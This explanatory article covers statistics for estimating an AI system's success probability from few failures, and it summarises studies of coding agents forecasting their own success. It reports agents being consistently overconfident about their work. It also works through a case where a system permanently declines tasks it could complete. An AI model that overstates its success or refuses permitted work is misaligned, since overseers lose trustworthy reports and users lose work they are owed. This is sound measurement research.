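# How an AI system can learn an accurate model of its own capabilities from sparse failure data

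## Success probabilities and what a few failures can show

An AI system's self-model is its set of estimates of how likely it is to succeed at different tasks. A coding agent might estimate a 99% chance of success for a routine bug fix and 60% for a change to an unfamiliar compiler. If its self-model is accurate, it will succeed about that often at each over many attempts. The system can use these estimates to decide whether to proceed or ask for help, and its supervisors can use them to decide which work to check.

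A system can learn its self-model from the record of its past attempts, but a capable system's record consists almost entirely of successes. If it fails once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts yield about ten failures, and those ten provide nearly all the evidence about its limits. Failures also tend to cluster on certain kinds of task, so a system that succeeds 99% of the time overall can have a success rate of only 80% on a kind of task that matters to the user. Researchers therefore look for additional evidence about failure, for instance in other systems' records, in harder tasks or in signals from inside the model. How much of this evidence a system needs depends on how much it can infer from its own few failures, which can largely be calculated.

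Developers rarely publish figures that would let outsiders judge a self-model's accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It finds dozens of benchmark results but no measure of whether the models' confidence matched their performance.

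### The system's estimate and the overseer's measurement

A system's success probability on a task x, written p(x), is the proportion of attempts at x that it would complete over many repetitions with the same tools, instructions and time limit. The self-model is a function m that assigns each task x a number m(x) between 0 and 1. It is accurate where m(x) is close to p(x).

Nobody can observe p(x) directly. An overseer sees outcomes, each a 1 or a 0, usually from one or a few attempts at each task. Those outcomes allow a fair estimate of the average of p(x) over a group of tasks, but estimating p(x) for a single task is harder unless someone reruns it many times. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note that recovering every individual probability is impossible in general, which is why recent work has aimed at guarantees for subgroups instead.

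The system's side of the comparison is also hard to observe. A language model can express confidence in a stated percentage, in the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or in behaviour such as hedging and refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. An overseer who scores only one signal has therefore tested only one expression of the self-model. The use of a confidence estimate also depends on when the system gives it. In-advance confidence, stated before the system attempts the task, can inform the decision to attempt it. After-the-fact confidence, stated when the work is finished but the result is still unknown, can only direct the checking.

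Grading errors can also distort a system's failure record. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, studied four open-weight language models on 224,000 answers to factual questions and later found that the automatic scorer had been rejecting correct answers contained in longer sentences. It rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted from one model and 26% from another. Fixing the scorer raised one model's accuracy by 13 points and moved that model from first to third of four in how much its confidence revealed about its errors. Even with the corrected labels, the models got between 37% and 52% of the questions wrong on the main dataset. When failures are rare, a much smaller grading error rate does comparable damage. If a system truly fails 10 tasks in 1,000 and the grader wrongly fails 1% of the good work, the record will show about 20 failures, half of them false.

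### A clean record: the rule of three

Suppose the grading is sound and the system completes n attempts without a single failure. Let p now stand for the failure rate, and assume that it is the same on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

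(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With n = 300 the bound is 1%, or 0.99% without the approximation. Three hundred attempts without failure therefore leave open the possibility that the system fails once in a hundred. A system with exactly that failure rate would get through 300 attempts unscathed about one time in twenty. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and 0.01% takes 30,000. (The bound is one-sided. An analyst who wants a 95% interval with 2.5% in each tail should replace the 3 with about 3.7, which gives 1.2% for 300 attempts.)

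Drug safety has used the rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a trial records no case of a suspected side effect, and it applies to subgroups of patients as well as to the whole trial. Likewise, if only 40 of an AI system's 300 clean attempts were of one kind, the bound for that kind rises to about 7%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The same question applies to an AI agent, whose record will look clean if its tests miss silent errors. The rule, with miles in place of attempts, also determines how far driverless cars must travel to establish their safety.

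### Two failures in 200 attempts

Once a few failures have occurred, the standard conservative tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It keeps every failure rate under which the observed count would not have been too surprising. Take 2 failures in 200 attempts. The upper limit is the rate at which 2 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ C(200, k) p^k (1 − p)^(200 − k) = 0.025, summing over k = 0, 1, 2

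The solution is p ≈ 3.6%. The lower limit, about 0.1%, is the rate at which 2 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. You don't have to solve the sums by hand, because both limits are percentiles of the Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. For x events in n trials, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x) (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026).

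The observed failure rate is 1%, but the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one failure in 800 attempts to one in 28. An overseer choosing between checking everything and checking nothing might well choose differently at one in 800 than at one in 28.

This interval is called "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution, but the name is slightly misleading. As *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains, its coverage (the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true rate) is at least 95% but can be higher. This guarantee makes exact intervals wider than approximate ones. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how much wider, and adds that some regulators insist on them anyway because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

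The textbook alternative is the normal approximation. It takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 2 failures in 200 attempts, the formula gives an interval of −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The upper end is a worse problem because it is too low but looks reasonable. The interval rules out a failure rate of 3%, yet a system with that rate would produce 2 or fewer failures in 200 attempts about 6% of the time. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%.

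The approximation is poor here because it treats the number of failures as a symmetric bell curve, whereas a count that averages 2 cannot fall below 0 and has a long tail above. It also estimates the spread from the same few failures, so a sample with unusually few failures gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 13% of samples of 200 contain no failures and therefore produce a zero-width interval. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate less than 87% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, the normal 95% interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on average, even though most of the accuracies were far from 0 or 1. They also computed such intervals for real models on a 20-question test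 of tool use, and some extended past 100% or had zero width.

For a single group of tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements, which performed about equally well in their simulations. One is the Wilson score interval, a reworking of the normal approximation that neither shrinks to a point nor runs past 0% or 100%. The other is Bayesian, and it also yields the single probability that a self-model needs. Before seeing data, treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). After f failures and s successes, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

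Beta(1 + f, 1 + s)

For 2 failures in 200 attempts, the posterior is Beta(3, 199). Its mean is 3/202, or 1.5%, and its central 95% runs from about 0.3% to 3.5%. The mean is also the probability that the next attempt fails, so a system could use 98.5% as a crude estimate of its success probability for the group, which is one value in its self-model.

The starting assumption, or prior, acts like one imagined failure and one imagined success. The extra success barely changes the estimate because there are already hundreds of real ones, but the extra failure adds to only two real ones and raises the estimated failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. When failures are sparse, the prior always has a noticeable effect like this, so an analyst has to choose it with some care. One principled option is to estimate it from other groups of tasks, as partial pooling does.

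This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but in evaluations of AI systems they often aren't. Suppose the 300 clean attempts were 10 tasks run 30 times each, and that the system either always or never succeeds at a given task. The record then contains 10 independent observations, and the 95% bound on the share of tasks the system fails rises from 1% to 26%. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated milder clustering, such as several questions about one passage of text. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as stated across sample sizes.

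### Ten failures in 1,000 tasks

Suppose a system has attempted 1,000 tasks once each and failed 10. Forty of the tasks belong to one recognisable group, such as changes to database schemas, and 8 of the failures are in that group. The other 2 failures are among the remaining 960 tasks.

The overall failure rate is 1%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. The group of 40 has an observed rate of 20%, with an interval of 9% to 36%. The interval for the remaining 960 tasks is about 0.03% to 0.75%. The two group intervals are far apart, so ten failures are enough to show that the groups differ. The larger rate is still uncertain by a factor of four.

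That conclusion depends on defining the group before looking at the failures, because chance often produces patterns that someone can find afterwards. If ten failures landed at random across 25 groups of 40 tasks, then nearly nine times in ten at least one group would contain two or more of them, and its observed failure rate would be 5% or higher against 1% overall. Finding two of the ten failures in one group is therefore no evidence that the group is harder, though eight of ten would be far more than chance would produce.

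One self-model might give every task a 99% chance of success, while another gives 80% to the tasks in the group of 40 and 99.8% to the rest. The second is more useful because it shows an overseer which tasks to check. Only some scoring methods reflect this difference.

#### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should complete 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts.

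The constant 99% forecast puts every prediction in one bin. The average stated probability and the share of successes are both 99%, so its ECE is exactly zero. The forecast that distinguishes the groups has an ECE of about 0.0001, because 99.8% is a rounded figure. The uninformative self-model therefore scores very slightly better on this measure. Cacioli describes the same problem with a hypothetical model that reports 90% on every question and gets 90% right.

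Binning makes matters worse when failures are rare. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), for example, uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. This puts every forecast between 90% and 100% in the same bin, which may hold nearly all the forecasts for a system that usually succeeds. A self-model could forecast a 91% chance of success on each of 100 tasks where the system never fails, and 99.9% on each of the other 900, where all ten failures occur. Its lower forecasts would be on the wrong tasks. But because all the forecasts share a bin, the ECE would be only the difference between their average, 99.01%, and the success rate, 99%, which is 0.0001.

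Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping loss for the error that ECE misses, which arises when tasks with different true probabilities receive the same forecast. They give the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns a set of patients a 60% risk, when some of them are certain to have cancer and the others have a 20% risk. The remedy is to compute calibration separately within groups. In the running example, a table with two rows would show that the constant forecast is 19 points too high in the group of 40 and less than one point too low elsewhere. The average of those gaps, weighted by group size, is still only 1.5 points, so the separate rows are more informative than the average.

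Overconfidence, the amount by which the average stated success probability exceeds the actual success rate, has the same limitation as ECE because it is also zero for the constant forecast.

#### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. Its chief virtue is that it rewards honesty. Suppose the true success probability is p and the system states q. The expected score is

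p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q = p. The system therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Squaring is necessary here because the expected absolute difference would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and a system with an 80% chance of success would minimize it by claiming 100%.

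The constant 99% forecast scores 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. For the forecast that distinguishes the groups, the 40 tasks contribute 8 × 0.8² + 32 × 0.2² = 6.4 and the other 960 contribute about 2.0, so the score is 8.4 / 1,000 = 0.0084. The better self-model gets the lower score, but both scores round to 0.01. A third self-model, which gives every task a 100% chance of success, scores 0.0100, almost the same as the constant 99% forecast.

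The gain is small because of the p(1 − p) term in the formula above, which comes from chance alone and which no forecaster can remove. If every task within a group has the same success probability, the decomposition that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use splits the constant forecast's score of 0.0099 into 0.0015 of grouping loss and 0.0084 of irreducible loss, with no calibration loss. That condition may be false. If the system is certain to fail 8 of the 40 tasks and certain to complete the other 32, a finer self-model could remove most of the supposedly irreducible loss. The Brier score does not distinguish between these cases, so a score of 0.0084 is compatible with both the best possible self-model and a rather poor one.

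The difference is easier to see as a proportion of the constant forecast's score, which here gives an improvement of 15%. Analysts can also use the log loss, another proper scoring rule, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It falls by nearly 40%, from 0.056 to 0.034, and is infinite for a system that gives itself a 100% chance of success and fails even once.

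#### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn failure. Ties count as half a win, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

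In the example there are 990 × 10 = 9,900 such pairs. The constant forecast ties on all of them and gets 0.50. The forecast that distinguishes the groups wins the 958 × 8 = 7,664 pairs that match a success from the large group with a failure from the small one. It loses the 64 pairs that run the other way and ties on the remaining 2,172. Counting each tie as half a win, its total is 8,750 out of 9,900, an AUROC of 0.88. This is a large increase from a change of forecast that barely shifted the Brier score.

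A system can perform well and still have poor discrimination. In Cacioli's experiment, the most accurate of the four models, Gemma-2, got 37% of answers wrong and had the lowest AUROC, 0.76. The least accurate, an untuned Llama 3, got 52% wrong and had the highest AUROC, 0.85. These results show that nobody can infer the quality of a self-model from a success rate. Four models on two datasets are too few to establish that more capable models have worse self-models, and Cacioli found no such pattern on the second dataset.

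The AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, not on their size. A system that gave 50% to the group of 40 and 90% to everything else would still have an AUROC of 0.88, even though it badly underrated itself. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale and the AUROC still measures whether it is informative. But an overseer who plans to act on the stated probabilities needs the scale to be right, and correcting it requires failures to compare them with.

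#### Precision and recall

The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are, so it is a poor measure of the work needed to catch them. Precision and recall together give a better measure. If a low forecast is treated as a flag that the system may fail, precision is the share of flagged tasks that do fail, and recall is the share of all failures that are flagged. Flagging the group of 40 gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 80%. An overseer who reviewed those 40 tasks, 4% of the total, would catch 8 of the 10 failures and find nothing wrong in the other 32 tasks. Catching the last two failures would mean reviewing every task, at a precision of 1%. Averaged over recall, precision is 0.16, against 0.01 for the constant forecast.

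Papers differ on whether to prefer this measure for rare events. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), which deals with forecasts of war, favours it because the AUROC gives as much credit for predicting the many uneventful cases as for predicting the few that matter. *Resolving power* (2023) accepts that the precision-recall curve is often recommended for lopsided data, but objects that estimates of it are imprecise in small samples, particularly when one outcome is rare. Precision and recall are useful to an overseer with a fixed budget for review because they measure what share of the flagged cases are failures and what share of the failures are flagged. Their imprecision in small samples is a reason to publish the counts beside them.

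The scores for all four self-models, worked out on the same 1,000 tasks, are as follows.

| Stated success probability | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Average precision for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every task | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 99% for every task | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 80% for the group of 40, 99.8% for the rest | 0.0001 | 0.0084 | 0.034 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
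| 50% for the group of 40, 90% for the rest | 0.1060 | 0.0212 | 0.133 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

Uneven failure shows up clearly in AUROC, in precision and recall, and in calibration computed within each group. It shows up faintly in the Brier score and not at all in the ECE. AUROC, precision and recall don't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low, so an evaluation needs at least one of AUROC or precision and recall, along with a proper scoring rule or within-group calibration.

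The choice matters when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose schema changes grow from 4% to 20% of the system's work. Its overall failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. The self-model that distinguishes the groups remains calibrated without any new learning, because its estimate for each group is still right. The constant 99% forecast, which had a perfect ECE the month before, is now overconfident by about 3 points, and the system can learn this only from further failures.

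In this example, even the measures that expose uneven failure are based on only ten failures. The AUROC is 0.88 almost entirely because 8 of those 10 fell in the flagged group. The exact 95% interval for that share is 44% to 97%, which gives an AUROC between about 0.71 and 0.97. The forecast of 80% and 99.8% also has an unfair advantage, because it is scored on the same tasks its numbers came from. A fair test would use new tasks, but at this failure rate another 1,000 would produce only about ten more failures.

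## Coding models that forecast their own success

Most experiments on self-forecasting avoid the shortage of failures by using tasks that the model often gets wrong. In earlier work, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked whether a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They called the predicted probability of a correct answer P(IK), for "I know". In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues extended the idea to P(IS), for "I succeed", on tasks that require a long series of file edits, shell commands and test runs. Programming suits these experiments because automatic tests show whether an attempt worked.

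*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how models forecast their own success. The first collected models' confidence before they attempted short tasks, the second offered them a series of paid contracts to test whether they learned from failure, and the third tracked their forecasts during longer tasks. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

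### Forecasts on short tasks

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each describe a Python function to write. Barkan and colleagues showed a model the task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the percentage chance that it would succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted the task separately. Models that normally reason before they answer were not allowed to, because they could otherwise have solved the task in their hidden reasoning before forecasting.

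Every model was overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. In the Claude family, the more capable models were less overconfident and appeared to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend, but several of their models had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models. Failure was common. All the models in the original line-up failed the same 193 tasks and solved the same 271, so each one's failure rate was between 17% and 76%.

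Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models less directly. In one test, each model ranked four multiple-choice questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The researchers compared this ranking with the model's errors and, where two questions had the same result, with the length of its answers. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, against 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models ranked the questions no better than four comparable models without reasoning (68.3% against 68.7%), although they got fewer of them wrong (12% against 20%).

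Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably fail, along with the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France, explaining that it might choose Berlin, and then answered correctly when tested. The task is hard because a model that can supply the answer once can usually supply it again. A model could still succeed, for example by generating something at random and asking for it in a later session, where it would have no memory of it. None of the models proposed such a question. This is evidence that models are bad at searching for their own weak points, which is a different skill from recognising a hard task when someone presents one.

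### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time. The model estimated its chance of success at each task, then accepted or declined the contract. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them without any change to its weights.

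To fix the failure rate, the researchers used only the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. For the two newest models, they replaced the few tasks that no longer fit these groups. They then used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before it. The design leaves out the 676 tasks on which the models differed, which are probably the ones where a model would most need an accurate estimate of its own limits.

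By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted everything had seen eight results, four of them failures on average. Every model still put its chance of success above 50% on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts somewhat. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts offered, the right proportion, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became less overconfident and earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets despite being larger, and several small models got worse with experience at distinguishing contracts they would complete from those they would fail.

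The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROCs rose only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not rise at all. With half the contracts solvable and $1 at stake each way, the arithmetic is

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ × (share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model is offered 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable contracts, and it gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It forecasts a 95% chance of success for 70 of the solvable contracts and 50 of the unsolvable ones, and 80% for the rest. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 50%, it takes all 200 and breaks even. If it accepts only those at 95%, it gains $70 and loses $50, a profit of 10 cents per contract offered, compared with 50 cents for a model with perfect foresight. The forecasts are the same in both cases,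 with an AUROC of 0.60, so the extra profit comes entirely from the stricter acceptance rule.

Real forecasts give similar figures. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), an earlier post on the same benchmark, calculates what each model would earn if it acted on its stated probabilities. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every contract. With the best possible cut-off, a stated probability of 97%, it would have earned about 10 cents per contract, but finding that cut-off requires knowing the results.

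Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and it accounted for nearly all the decisions. The cut-offs were higher than a profit-maximizer would choose, which the researchers interpret as aversion to risk. From the cut-offs they derived a utility function u, a measure of how much the model values each total profit w. At the cut-off t, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining:

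t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

They count it as a sign of rationality that u always rises with profit. This adds little, because it would be true of any cut-off t strictly between 0 and 1. Rearranging the equation shows that each extra dollar is worth (1 − t)/t times the one before, which is always positive. The supposed risk aversion would also be extreme, since a cut-off of 80% makes each extra dollar worth a quarter of the one before. A model that treated its stated percentages as too high would make the same choices, and the experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion.

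The prompt instructed models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and stated that an earlier failure on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident. The experiment therefore measured how well models apply that lesson when the prompt states it explicitly, and GPT-4.1 hardly applied it.

### A summary of past results

An agent can't keep its whole history in context for long, so a short summary would be more practical. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) tested such a summary on quiz questions in *Credence Calibration Game?*, which Barkan and colleagues cite as the closest work to their own second experiment. A model first played a game in which it answered questions, stated its confidence between 50% and 99%, and received points. The researchers then added a summary of the game to the prompt for a new set of questions. The summary included the model's accuracy, average confidence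 and score, and whether it had been overconfident.

The summaries reduced calibration error, though often not by much. Llama 3.1 70B got about 20% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA wrong, and there its ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.65. On harder academic questions, where Qwen2.5 72B failed more than half the time, ECE was still 0.39, down from 0.52, and accuracy fell by about two points. The models gave these confidence ratings with their answers, so the results don't show whether a summary would help a model decide what to attempt.

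Fang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the game: a logarithmic rule, which is proper, and a rule that adds points for a right answer and deducts the same number for a wrong one, for instance 99 points at 99% confidence and 26 at 60%. The second rule is not proper, because a player with a 60% chance of being right expects about 20 points from claiming 99% confidence and only 5 from claiming 60%. Yet the models' calibration improved about as much under this rule as under the logarithmic one. The models apparently responded mostly to being told that they had been overconfident, and little to the points. A later version of the work, retitled *REHEARSE*, also has the model reason step by step before answering. In that version, ten rounds of the game were about as useful as fifty, and a hundred rounds made one model's calibration worse.

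### What a declined task conceals

In the contract experiment, a model that declined a task received only a confirmation of its decision, with no information about whether its code would have passed. Barkan and colleagues knew the outcome because they had run every task separately, but a deployed agent has no such record. This is the selective labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes it observes.

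A system can correct overconfidence more easily than underconfidence. If it overrates itself on some kind of task, it will attempt the task, fail and get evidence of its mistake, but if it underrates itself, it will decline the task and get no evidence.

Take a system that completes 80% of database schema changes but doesn't know it. Each job pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, and the system accepts when it puts its chance at 50% or more. Starting from the Beta(1, 1) prior, its estimate after s successes and f failures is

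(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

The estimate is at least 50% as long as successes at least equal failures. If the first attempt fails, which happens 20% of the time, the estimate drops to 33%. The system then declines every later schema change, so the estimate stays at 33%. In other systems, failures will first overtake successes after a few attempts, and those systems will stop accepting work too. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that failures ever overtake successes is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. One in four such systems will therefore permanently refuse work that would have earned them an average of 60 cents a job.

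The system can correct this by attempting a few of the jobs it would otherwise decline. Suppose it attempts a random one in ten. A stuck system needs exactly one more success to recover, which takes 1.7 trials on average, or about 17 jobs offered. If its true success rate is 20% and it was right to decline, each trial loses 60 cents on average, or 6 cents per job it would have declined. Developers can reduce this loss by running the trials in a sandbox or on jobs that a person will check anyway.

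Random trials of declined tasks also give the overseer an unbiased estimate of the system's failure rate across all tasks. Suppose a system accepts 900 of 1,000 tasks and fails 5 of them. It tries 10 of the 100 declined tasks at random and fails 4. Each trial represents ten declined tasks, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 5 + 40 = 45 failures, or 4.5%. The failure rate on accepted tasks alone is 0.6%. The 4.5% estimate is rough, since 4 failures in 10 trials are compatible with any failure rate from 12% to 74% among the declined tasks.

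### Forecasts during and after the work

During a long task, a model can get evidence about whether it will succeed before it sees a result, such as how quickly it finds the fault. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use such evidence. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. The model estimated its chance of eventual success after every call, and estimated again whether it had succeeded after submitting its work. Failure was again common. GPT-4.1 scored 55% on this benchmark and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62%, according to published results that Ezra and colleagues collected.

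The researchers expected forecasts to improve as the work went on, but for most models they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing a task than at the first step. The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose early and then fell below where they had started. These models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to complete, but their confidence also crept up on tasks they went on to fail, which erased the difference. Reasoning models, which could reason freely this time, did no better than the others.

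Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar study on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, forecast the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run it. During the work, it based its forecasts on a record of the steps so far, and afterwards on the finished patch. In another version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success.

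| Model and success rate | Forecast | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | before | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | after | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | before | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | after | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
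| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | before | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | after | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every forecast in the table is badly overconfident. Before starting, Gemini gave itself an average 99% chance of success. An overseer who knew only each model's success rate and predicted it for every task would have gotten better Brier scores than any of these forecasts: 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

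All three models distinguished their successes from their failures better before the work than in the standard review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task was. The evidence that the models did better beforehand is thin. With only 35 successes among 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and the case rests on all of them being in the same direction.

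Claude's confidence mostly fell as the work went on. Its average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was 10 points below its actual success rate. The drop was similar on successful and unsuccessful tasks, and if anything slightly larger on the successful ones, so an overseer who treated falling confidence as a warning would have stopped some runs that were going to succeed. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models. Their models judged their own work as they did it, whereas here a second agent read the record. The models and the benchmark also differed, so the cause is unclear.

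Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, a patch meant to make a library catalogue return a missing identifier failed. The standard reviewer had judged the one-line addition sensible and given it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it found that a later function would still leave the identifier out. Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for standard reviews.

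### Platt scaling

A reviewer's ECE can fall without the reviewer learning anything about particular patches. If a model fails most tasks but predicts success on most of them, lowering every forecast by the same amount will improve its calibration. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered forecasts on good and bad patches. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt lowered them almost equally. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two models detected some faults, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

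A developer who has some results can make a uniform correction more precisely with Platt scaling. This passes each stated probability x through an S-shaped curve:

adjusted probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

The developer chooses a and b so that the adjusted probabilities fit a set of known outcomes as closely as possible. The best-fitting b always makes the average adjusted probability equal to the actual success rate in those data, which removes the overconfidence. The value of a depends on how well the original forecasts tracked the outcomes. If they tracked them only weakly, a is small and every adjusted forecast is close to the overall success rate.

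A made-up reviewer with roughly the same scores as GPT's shows the effect. It gives 60 patches a 90% chance of success, and 24 of them (40%) work. It gives another 40 patches a 50% chance, and 11 of them (27.5%) work. Its ECE is 0.39, its Brier score 0.39 and its AUROC 0.57. Platt scaling with a = 1.41 and b = −1.67 lowers the 90% forecasts to 40% and the 50% forecasts to 27.5%. These match the true rates, so the ECE falls to zero. The Brier score falls to 0.224, almost the same as the 0.228 from forecasting the overall success rate of 35% for every patch. The AUROC is still 0.57 because the patches are in the same order, so the reviewer is no better at telling working patches from broken ones.

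With GPT's actual reviews, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt reduced it only to 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that for GPT the prompt added nothing recalibration couldn't supply. They don't report fitting the curve on different tasks from those used to measure the ECE, and a curve usually looks better on the tasks used to fit it. A success rate of 35 in 100 has a 95% interval of 26% to 45%, so the adjusted forecasts could easily be off by several percentage points on new tasks. To learn which tasks it will fail, a system needs information that its stated forecasts lack, perhaps from training on outcomes or from a predictor outside the model.

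### When failures are rare

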